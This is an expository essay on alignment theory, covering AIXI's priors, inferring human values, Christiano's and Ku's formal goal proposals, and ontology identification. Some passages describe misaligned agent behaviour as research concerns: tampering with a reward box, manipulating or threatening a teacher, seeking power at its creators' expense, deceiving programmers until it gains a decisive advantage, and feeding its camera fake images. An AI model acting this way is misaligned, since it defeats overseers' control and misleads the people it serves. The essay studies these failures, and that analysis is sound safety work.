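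Suppose AIXI gives this environment a probability of about 99% and its usual mixture about 1%. The prior is still universal, because every computable environment still has some weight. If total future reward lies between 0 and 1, leaving the policy earns nothing in this environment and at most 1 under the usual mixture, so its expected value is below 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it does, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so the 99% doesn't change.

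In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI makes no error of calculation in doing so. An agent that cared only about its next reward would do well at the same task because it would ignore the threat of a bad future.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime and two possible actions per turn. It treats the actions as if a coin toss had decided in advance, for each turn, whether to swap their effects. Since all patterns of swaps are equally likely, both actions always have the same expected result, and AIXI has no reason to prefer either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, the version that a finite computer could run, from taking any action.

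These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines that produce them unnatural, but they are hard to rule out. One could require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because its translator needs one bit for every turn of the agent's life. But it could still allow the dogmatic prior. Running the standard machine's programs on the bad machine takes only about 7 extra bits in the 99% example, and the translator in the other direction can also be short if the policy is simple. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. Seven extra bits would raise the limit on a pure predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, but they can determine whether an agent that acts learns or does nothing.

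The results also weaken an earlier argument for AIXI. Hutter had proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, some environment rewards the policy's choices and punishes the rival's, so no rival can do at least as well everywhere. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. That choice determines the prior, so unlimited computing power solves the planning problem only for a given prior.

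### Exploration and uncomputable questions

An agent could correct a bad prior by trying more things. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a time as if it were true. Another method, BayesExp, makes an agent's average performance approach the best possible in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that the agent must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The agent could also meet the standard by falling into a trap with very low rewards, because the standard measures only how well it does from its present position.

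Stronger guarantees do not remove the danger. Leike and Hutter listed "strong asymptotic optimality" as unattainable. It requires an agent's performance itself, not just its average, to approach the best possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that achieves it if it looks only a limited distance ahead. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents of this kind must try everything infinitely often. Eventually, every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which for most agents would mean being incapacitated.

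A commenter on the forum post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggested a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions until it learns that it is not in hell. This could work if the operator already knows which actions are safe, but that knowledge has to come from people. No fixed training period would be long enough for every prior, because a bad prior could favour a world where the punishments begin only after training ends.

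Some problems also have no general solution on any finite computer. Leike and Hutter proved that finding a policy within a given margin of the best is undecidable for the full range of environments that AIXI considers. Safety checks are similarly limited by the halting problem. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever take a forbidden action, because the action might immediately follow a calculation that may or may not end. Designers can avoid this limit by using only programs they can check, so it is probably a less serious obstacle than a bad prior or dangerous exploration.

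### The sealed box

Soares's essay for MIRI describes an indestructible box that scores a program's answers to questions about pictures. Brute force works here because the program receives the score as a number, which gives it a criterion for search and something to maximize in planning, and because it has a steady supply of data for prediction. The bad priors that Leike and Hutter describe are also less of a threat if each answer affects only the next score, since an agent can then safely look just one step ahead.

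A program can score well by tampering with an ordinary box, and tampering is most worthwhile for a program that plans far ahead. Suppose honest answers earn 95 points a round, while opening the box earns nothing for ten rounds and then 100 points a round. Over 100 rounds, honesty earns 9,500 points and tampering 9,000. Over 1,000 rounds, honesty earns 95,000 and tampering 99,000. A program that searches every plan will discover how to open the box, though a weak program might never do so.

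Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not hack its own reward system, because doing so would lead to its death and therefore to little reward in the long run. But he also wrote that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. His argument against hacking applies only if tampering shortens the agent's life, and an agent that can plan far ahead could secure its survival first. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Soares and Fallenstein expect that punishing attempts to take control would only encourage the agent to deceive and placate its programmers until it could gain a decisive advantage.

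Sealing the box prevents all this only because the seal is assumed to hold, and only for tasks where a high score is all anyone wants. If the aim is to have more diamond in the world, even a perfectly protected score is useful only as long as it measures how much diamond there is.

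## Stating what people value

A programmer who cannot write down a good goal might let a machine work one out by watching people. Unlimited computing power should help, because the machine could then predict people as well as its data allowed. What the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem isolates the part of the task that prediction does not solve. In this problem, a machine with unlimited computing power receives a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

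The table covers everything the person would buy, choose or say, including their answers to questions about what they want, so none of their behavior is left to predict. But Christiano considered the problem of inferring their values wide open, and very tough even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

People make mistakes, and a machine that followed the table would repeat them. To do better, it has to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. A machine could use the rules of chess to identify a weak player's bad moves, but most of life has no such rules. Researchers normally judge a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the mistakes without labelling them. Christiano thinks that describing how people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour.

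Simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science might show the question of what people value to be badly defined. If the brain is optimizing anything, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for.

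### Any goal fits any behaviour

Machine-learning researchers call the task of inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Most of their methods assume that people choose the best available action, or at least choose better actions more often. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what is possible without such an assumption. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

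- A policy π gives the action that the person takes in each state of the world. It plays the part of Christiano's table, and the observer knows it perfectly.
- A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. It represents what the person wants, so it is closer to a utility function than to the signal that AIXI receives.
- A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits.

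A planner p and a reward function R fit a person with policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of planning would behave as the person does. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

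A machine might still hope to find a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever the person wants. To measure this, let V<sub>R</sub>(π) be the total reward that the machine's policy π can expect under R. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = max<sub>π′</sub> V<sub>R</sub>(π′) − V<sub>R</sub>(π)

For any policy π that the machine might choose:

max<sub>R</sub> Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max<sub>π′, R</sub> Reg(π′, R)

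The left side is the worst regret the chosen policy could have, given that any reward function might be the right one. The right side is half the worst regret that any policy could have. Comparing a reward function R with its negative shows why the bound holds. Suppose the available policies earn between 0 and 10 under R, and the machine's policy earns 7, so its regret is 3. Under −R, the best policy earns 0 and the machine's policy earns −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5. Choosing the R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies gives the bound.

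This part of the work was not very original. In a published review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially the same bound in 2017, for agents whose reward signal may be corrupt. The reviewer advised giving more emphasis to the result about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

One could try to choose among the accounts that fit in the way Solomonoff induction chooses among programs, by favouring the planner and reward function with the shortest joint description. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that this favours some absurd candidates, which they call degenerate pairs:

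- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour anyway. The reward function is zero everywhere.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational. The reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- The person hates everything they do and is as bad as possible at avoiding it. Both the reward function and the planner from the previous pair have their signs reversed.

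If a planner and reward function fit the person, applying the planner to the reward function generates the person's policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of these degenerate pairs consists of that program plus a few simple instructions, such as "pick the highest", so in any reasonable programming language its length is within a small number of bits of the minimum.

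Every sensible pair of a planner p and a reward function R also has a counterpart of about the same length in which all the person's values are reversed. The planner −p treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. One pair may be a few bits shorter in a given language, but that difference is an accident of notation, like the choice between writing a program to maximize a score and writing it to minimize the score's negative.

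In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length. The degenerate pairs remain competitive, although for two of them the planner must be able to read the program that computes the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But a combination that uses one degenerate pair for half of the possible situations and another for the rest could divide the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever way meets the requirement.

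The case that sensible pairs are *longer* than degenerate ones is weaker, and Mindermann and Armstrong present it as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair has to contain precise information about biases, including how their strength differs between situations. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. The NeurIPS reviewer at first thought the paper relied here on a strong and unjustified assumption, but found the explanation convincing after reading a response to the review.

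This argument still has a gap. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might work by applying a sensible planner to a sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer, so the sensible pair could be the simplest one available despite being complicated. But if brains are the "complicated mess" of interacting processes that Christiano describes, it would be surprising if the shortest program divided so neatly into what a person wants and how they pursue it. Even if it did, the reversed twin would fit the behaviour just as well.

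### A smoker, read three ways

Consider someone who smokes every morning and looks both ways before crossing the road. Give each action a reward of +1 if the person wants to do it and −1 if they want not to, with the opposite number for leaving it undone. At least three accounts fit the behaviour exactly:

| Account | How the person plans | Reward for smoking | Reward for looking both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
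| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | +1 | +1 |
| Addicted | Takes the action with the highest reward, except that they always accept a cigarette | −1 | +1 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | −1 |

A machine acting on the rational account would leave the smoker's cigarettes alone or buy more, while one acting on the addicted account would help the smoker quit. A machine acting on the anti-rational account would also help the smoker quit, but it would help the smoker get run over as well.

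Suppose the machine only has to decide whether to take the cigarettes away. If the smoker wants to smoke, taking them earns −1 and leaving them earns +1. If the smoker wants to stop, the rewards are reversed. Either choice has a regret of 2, the largest possible in this example, under one account of what the smoker wants. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 under both accounts. That is half the maximum, and the machine cannot guarantee less, so it cannot beat the bound.

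Asking the smoker helps less than one might expect, because speaking is an action too, so the table already contains the answer. If the smoker says, "I wish I could quit," all three accounts can explain it. The smoker means it on the addicted account, and enjoys the sympathy on the rational account. On the anti-rational account, the remark has a low reward and is one more thing the smoker says against their own wishes.

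Choosing the simplest account gives a poor answer in this case. The rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally short, while the addicted account is longer because it needs an exception for cigarettes. Yet many smokers and their friends would choose the addicted account.

A smoker might also sign up for a scheme that fines them for every cigarette. Most people would take this as good evidence of addiction, because they assume that plans made calmly are a better guide to what someone wants than choices made during a craving. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from the table.

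### Adding assumptions, brain data and experiments

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from their theorem only that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, since people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and no observation can establish them. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In *Preferences as an Instinctive Stance*, Armstrong distinguishes this way of looking at people from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which attributes beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it. Armstrong's purpose is to find out what people prefer in order to satisfy those preferences, not to make better predictions.

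The hope is that a few such assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest. But Mindermann and Armstrong compare judging that a friend has made a mistake to other social skills, which are easy for people and very hard to put into code. Unlimited computing power could not choose the assumptions, but if someone wrote them down, it could work out what they imply for every person and situation.

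Even a correct account of a person might not make a safe goal. Suppose a machine correctly infers that the smoker is addicted, and it can alter the smoker's brain. The smoker's choices earn less than the maximum under the smoker's own reward function, so the machine can score higher by making the smoker pursue that reward perfectly. A further appendix to the paper derives this result for anyone who is less than fully rational, with the caveat that the mathematics does not yet include a concept of mental integrity or self-determination.

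#### Looking inside the brain

Another way forward is to use more than behaviour to work out what people value, because exactly opposite goals can lead to the same action. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She might want the money, having calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his manner that his hand is better.

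Alice's algorithm would distinguish them. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. A machine that could read the algorithm could identify which version Alice uses, as long as the variable that seems to represent her chance of winning really does. The variables in a human brain aren't labelled, so someone would have to establish what the patterns of activity refer to, which is a version of the problem of finding things inside a world model. Brain data also leaves open which process counts as the person's goal. For example, a smoker's brain presumably contains both a craving and a wish to be rid of it.

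#### When can behaviour identify preferences?

Economists have studied the same question for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the methods of both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that both assume people act to maximize expected reward. Methods based on this assumption can be very useful. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, which improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Route choice is the kind of narrow domain where Christiano expects simple models to work.

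Even for a planner that the observer knows exactly, behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one can take any bounded function Φ of the state and change the reward r to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and β is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The person in effect receives a bonus for each state they are in, and pays in advance for the discounted bonus of the state they enter next. Over a lifetime the extra terms cancel except for the first, Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which is the same for every plan. The behaviour therefore stays the same. This is harmless until the environment changes and actions start to have different effects. The terms no longer cancel, and a machine that had learned r′ could then act on preferences that the person never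 had.

With weaker assumptions about how a person plans, an observer can infer less about what they value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do and whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then identify the person's favourite action in each state, but generally not how they rank the others. The paper gets guarantees about the whole reward function by assuming "Boltzmann rationality", a precise form of the idea that people choose better actions more often. It acknowledges that real people cannot be perfectly Boltzmann-rational, because they would have to estimate the value of every action exactly.

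*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies bias in a user who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates, like someone at a row of slot machines. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. To the user, it will seem to succeed 70% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If the user makes the same kind of mistake with every option, their choices will have exactly the same statistics as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed as often as these seem to, so the observer can only guess which user it is watching.

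An observer who is allowed to interfere can better detect confirmation bias, in which users increasingly explain away failures as they become more confident in an option. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was already confident keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, the observer can make the two as easy to tell apart as it likes with a finite number of forced failures. They leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal this bias.

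This result is useful for real systems, which have limited data, but it doesn't solve the easy goal inference problem. Christiano's table already includes what the person would do after a long run of failures. Biechy and colleagues can interpret that behaviour because they assume that users want successes and choose among options by a known rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots trained on people's ratings. The training can produce useful behaviour, but the learned reward doesn't measure people's welfare without added assumptions that justify reading it that way.

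### Letting a simulated person decide

A programmer could define people's values as whatever they would conclude after enough thought, instead of inferring them from behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the speaker would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". As it stands, that phrase is an undefined symbol of the kind Yudkowsky warned about.

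Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace it with a computation:

1. Record one person's brain in great detail. Define H as the mathematical model of a brain that a brute-force search finds to explain the recordings.
2. Define T as an idealized computer with no limits on its memory or speed. A version of Python with unlimited memory would do.
3. Let H use T. The simulated person can build a pleasant place to work, create colleagues, simulate whole worlds and think for as long as they like.
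4. Eventually the simulated person outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

The AI's conduct can affect the number because the people inside the computation may simulate the AI and base the number on what it does. The AI only needs to reason about the likely result, not run the computation, just as a reader can guess that the simulated person would give a low number to an AI that tortured people.

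Christiano's table could stand in for H, since it gives the person's response to anything that T might display. His 2012 construction is therefore one possible answer to his own easy goal inference problem, if we assume that what people want is what they would decide on under these conditions. That assumption is normative. Christiano did not think he had an adequate solution, but he claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

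#### What critics objected to

Many of the objections come from *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that an AI could reason about such an abstract goal. He imagined programmers replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and telling the AI to find the recordings by brute force. The definition would still pick out the same number, and people would still know that it counted against torture, but an AI working from the formal definition alone could not discover this. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. Dai asked how it could ask them when nobody knows how to formalize "torture".

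This objection does not apply to an AI with unlimited computing power, because it could try every possible set of recordings. The hash example shows that a complete definition may be useless to a realistic machine, much as Shannon's chess program is. The original recordings are not encrypted, and Dai had no strong argument that an AI could not work with them, though it seemed implausible that an AI starting with modest computing power could.

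The definition of T also has to deal with programs that never end, because the simulated person might start one by accident. T could stop any program after a million years, but the person should eventually be able to run programs longer than any fixed limit. One participant proposed giving T a halting oracle, which would make it a hypercomputer. A separate worry about the brute-force search for H is that the shortest model that fits the recordings might not be a model of a brain at all. This worry belongs with the problem of the malign universal prior.

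Other critics questioned whether the number would be worth maximizing even if the computation ran perfectly. A person alone with unlimited computing power might neglect the task for simulated pleasures, or change a great deal while designing an environment from scratch. One critic thought that preventing such changes while organizing a society of simulated colleagues was far too hard for one person. Christiano added that the person would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

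Dai also raised the possibility that people's real values are largely selfish, in which case the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them and not the biological people outside. The simulated people may also try to predict the AI while choosing their number, and an AI that knew this might influence them towards a definition that was easy to satisfy. Another participant answered that the initial program should take no input and should avoid simulating the AI until the people inside can do so safely. This seems a sensible precaution, but like most of the replies, it relies on the simulated people's judgement.

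### Working out values from the brain's own standards

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI leaves less to the judgement of a simulated person. Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computation together with a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku then wrote the goal as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory, and summarized it as "AIXI for Friendliness". Combined with the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

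1. For each brain, consider every decision algorithm that it might be running, where a decision algorithm includes beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing.
2. Keep those that match the brain's workings. Translating a brain state into beliefs and preferences and then applying the algorithm must give the same result as letting the brain run and translating afterwards.
3. Choose the algorithm that best compresses the brain's behaviour while also being coherent in its probabilities, rational in pursuing its goals, and ambitious in how much it explains.
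4. Work out what the brain's concepts refer to. The simplest refer to the person's own sensations, and the rest are logical and causal combinations of these.
5. Simulate every way the person might go on to develop, and combine the resulting utility functions. Those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value get more weight, as do those that are likelier and that remain more recognizably the same person.
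6. Combine everyone's utility functions into a compromise by means of a social welfare function.

The program uses both remedies that Mindermann and Armstrong suggest. It looks inside the brain, and it makes a normative assumption, which Ku calls charity, that favors rational algorithms. Charity should exclude the anti-rational smoker. The smoker's standards for deciding what to value could then distinguish the rational smoker from the addicted one. If those standards reject wants that come from a craving, the wish to smoke counts for less, even though the smoker acts on it every day.

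One reader expected the code to include functions that nobody knows how to compute, and pointed to the one that maps each brain to "its rational self's values". Ku replied that only Kolmogorov complexity was uncomputable, that a finite approximation could replace it, and that the rest should be computable, though absurdly slow. Ku had written automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, and expected bugs in the others, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

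Some of the problems readers found were technical. The social welfare function ranked outcomes but did not determine whether a middling outcome was better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that this needed fixing. The compromise between people also changes if the model counts two outcomes as one, and the first version took the model's way of dividing up the world as given.

A deeper disagreement was about how much weight the program gives to remaining the same person. Ku wants to exclude "unrelated distortions" of value, meaning changes that do not come from satisfying the person's own higher standards. A critic replied that what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste, and that people's distortions are much of what makes them individuals. Ku answered that the program does not judge tastes from outside, because it uses the person's own standards to determine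 which changes to endorse. This answer is coherent, but it assumes that brains contain standards definite enough for the program to find.

In the discussion of a later presentation, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Dai made the related point that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play, and that their basic norms may leave much undecided. Some of those games might make people want to protect their views from further reflection. Dai preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. Ku replied that status games are a bigger problem for Christiano's design, which simulates the whole person with all their biases, whereas MetaEthical.AI is meant to follow only the person's good reasoning.

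Another participant in that discussion asked who is supposed to find a decision algorithm the better explanation. A being that could track every particle in a brain would predict the person perfectly without mentioning beliefs or desires. The participant would therefore want to instruct such a being to model people by people's own standards for attributing intentions. Ku's program looks specifically for decision algorithms, so it doesn't leave that choice to the machine. But the program's criteria for choosing among those algorithms serve the same purpose as the participant's instruction, and someone has to decide that they are the right criteria.

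### Has someone already written the program?

Yudkowsky claimed that nobody knows how to write a Python program that would be a nice AI, even for a computer larger than physics allows. If this means that nobody can write a complete candidate for the AI's goal, it looks false or nearly false. Ku's goal exists as code, and Christiano's could be coded once someone had the brain recordings. Those recordings and Ku's model of the world are data that nobody has. The halting problem is not a serious obstacle for either proposal, since a programmer could set very generous limits on every search and simulation.

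Neither proposal gives good reason to believe that its answer would be right. Anyone who understands the rules of chess can prove that Shannon's program finds a winning move whenever there is one. There is no comparable proof that Christiano's number or Ku's compromise reflects what is good for people, because the only definition of success is the one built into each program. Christiano's program relies on a person's conclusions being trustworthy after an extremely long and strange period of reflection. Ku's relies on values being what a brain's own higher standards would endorse, and on Ku's criteria identifying those standards correctly.

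These choices could change the answer in the smoker's case. Christiano's simulated smoker might decide in favour of smoking if simulated cigarettes were available and harmless, and against it if the simulation began in the middle of a failed attempt to quit. Ku's program might discount the craving as a distortion, or might count it as part of what the smoker's standards had become. Both programs would give a definite answer, but if the answers differed, running either for longer would not show which one to believe.

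The two proposals move the difficulty into their assumptions, but they also reduce it. Someone still has to choose whose judgement counts, under what conditions, and which changes of mind to respect, but nobody has to list everything that people value. Christiano and Ku were specific enough for critics to raise concrete objections about cigarettes, status games and simulated colleagues. The strongest surviving version of the claim is that nobody can both write a program for human values and argue convincingly that it is the right one.

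Both designs also need an agent that can pursue the goal. AIXI maximizes a signal that arrives from outside, while Christiano's number is the result of a calculation that nobody will ever finish, and Ku's utilities apply to events in the world. Ku's program receives a finished causal model that already includes those events. An agent that has to learn about the world through its senses would not start with such a model.

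## Pointing a goal at things in the world

When an agent builds its own world model, its designers do not know in advance what the model will contain. To give the agent a goal in the world, they still have to find the goal's objects in that model and connect the goal to them. Researchers call finding these objects ontology identification, because an ontology is the set of things a model treats as real.

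The usual test case is the diamond maximizer that Soares described. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of writing a program that, on a large enough computer, would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. It counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon and defines the agent's utility as the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded as they are in diamond. As in Soares's version, the simple goal keeps the complexity of human values out of the problem.

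An easier version puts the agent on a hypercomputer behind a perfect barrier, in a world without other agents that might predict what it will do, so it doesn't have to reason about itself. According to Arbital, ontology identification is then plausibly the main remaining difficulty. One reader of the entry doubted that making diamonds is much easier than the problem people really care about. If that is right, complex values account for less of the difficulty than one might think.

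### Three designs that fail

The simplest design gives AIXI a camera and rewards it according to how much diamond the pictures show. AIXI would look for the surest way to get high-scoring pictures. It could build a machine that takes over the camera and feeds it images of diamonds, which is far less work than turning planets into diamond.

If a world full of diamond and a world with a screen in front of the camera produce the same camera data, any program that scores only that data will give both worlds the same score. More computing power only makes the agent better at finding ways to produce the data. Extra cameras make the deception more laborious, but the agent can send false data through those too. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed putting the goal directly into the agent's utility function instead, so that tampering with an external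 system can't affect it.

The next design therefore looks for diamond inside AIXI's hypotheses instead of in the pictures. Suppose the best hypothesis is a program that simulates the whole room atom by atom. The amount of diamond is somewhere in the program's memory, but nobody knows where or in what form. The designers can interpret the program's outputs because these have to match the format of the camera's signal, but nothing else in the program has to follow a set format.

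The best predictor might model the room only indirectly, by simulating a large universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and starts predicting the camera's bits. To find the diamonds, the designers would have to decode that universe, find the civilization, decode its members' thoughts, identify a concept that resembles diamond, and hope that someone there had already worked out how much diamond was in the room.

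Unlimited computing power would let the designers try every rule for reading diamonds out of a program's memory, but they would still need a way to recognize the right one. Labelled examples alone would not narrow the choice enough. If a program had just 20 bits of memory and the designers correctly labelled 1,000 of its states, 2<sup>1,047,576</sup> yes-or-no rules for whether a diamond is present would still fit. Choosing the simplest rule that fits is risky because it might detect pictures of diamonds rather than diamonds themselves.

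A third design avoids unreadable programs by fixing the format in advance. Imagine designers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. They restrict the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, and store each atom as a type number followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Assume for simplicity that these universes can reproduce everything the designers have observed so far, and that the agent can calculate what its camera would receive in each one.

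The agent would work well in a universe of classical atoms. In ours, atoms have internal parts and obey quantum mechanics, so every hypothesis it can consider is false. As it collects evidence from quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis that fits is that the world outside contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera. An unrestricted agent would dismiss this hypothesis, because if it takes 10,000 bits more to describe than quantum physics alone, it gets only 2<sup>−10,000</sup> times the weight. The restricted agent has no better hypothesis, so it accepts this one and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world around the computer. Its next actions are hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect them to produce much real diamond.

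In effect, this agent cares only about diamond made of indivisible carbon atoms. When an agent maximizes expected utility, a possible world doesn't affect its choice if the agent assigns that world zero probability, or the same utility whatever it does. An agent that cannot believe in quarks therefore behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care about anything made of them.

With more computing power, the agent could simulate bigger atomic computers, but it would still have no quantum hypothesis. The designers could rewrite the format in terms of today's physics, and perhaps that would be enough. But people have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. If the designers are relying on having found the final laws of physics, they should at least state that assumption.

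### Translating a goal into a new world model

De Blanc calls the third failure an ontological crisis. The agent replaces its model with a better one, and its old goal has no definite meaning in the new model. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms.

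The proposed remedy applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> gives the probability of moving from any state of the old model to any other, and a table A<sub>0</sub> gives the probability of each observation in each state. T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> and A<sub>1</sub> do the same for the new model. The agent needs a translation φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states, and a translation ψ in the other direction. They should satisfy, as nearly as possible:

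ψ T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> φ ≈ T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> and φ T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ψ ≈ T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>

A<sub>0</sub> φ ≈ A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>1</sub> ψ ≈ A<sub>0</sub>

The upper line requires that each model work in place of the other. If an agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as it would from the new model directly. The lower line requires matching states to produce similar observations. Once the agent has found φ, it gives each new state the average utility of the old states that φ translates that state into.

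De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random translations and repeatedly made small improvements. The best of ten runs matched each end with its old counterpart, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope.

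The same translation would be more troublesome if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. It would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about one half, so the agent would stand one step from the right-hand end. In the four-cell corridor, "next to the last cell" and "two steps from the left wall" both describe the third cell. In the five-cell corridor they describe different cells, and the agent's choice is correct if the designer meant the first description but wrong if the designer meant the second.

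Real discoveries raise similar questions. Designers who knew only about atoms would not have said whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. The definition in Arbital's entry includes carbon-14, but only someone who had heard of neutrons could have written it. The answer matters little for diamonds. But once people think of a person as a combination of mental abilities and brain regions, they have to decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has only some of them. Translating a goal can therefore require a new value judgement, even if the original goal was clear.

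De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. Unlimited computing power would make it practical, since a program could compare all translations, to any chosen precision, instead of improving a few random ones. The method would also apply to AIXI's programs if they had limited memory, because such a program has a finite number of states. So the method is a candidate for an unbounded solution. But it works by finding a close match between two whole models, and there may not be one between a model of atoms and a simulated civilization that predicts camera signals.

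### Readable hypotheses, layered models and questions

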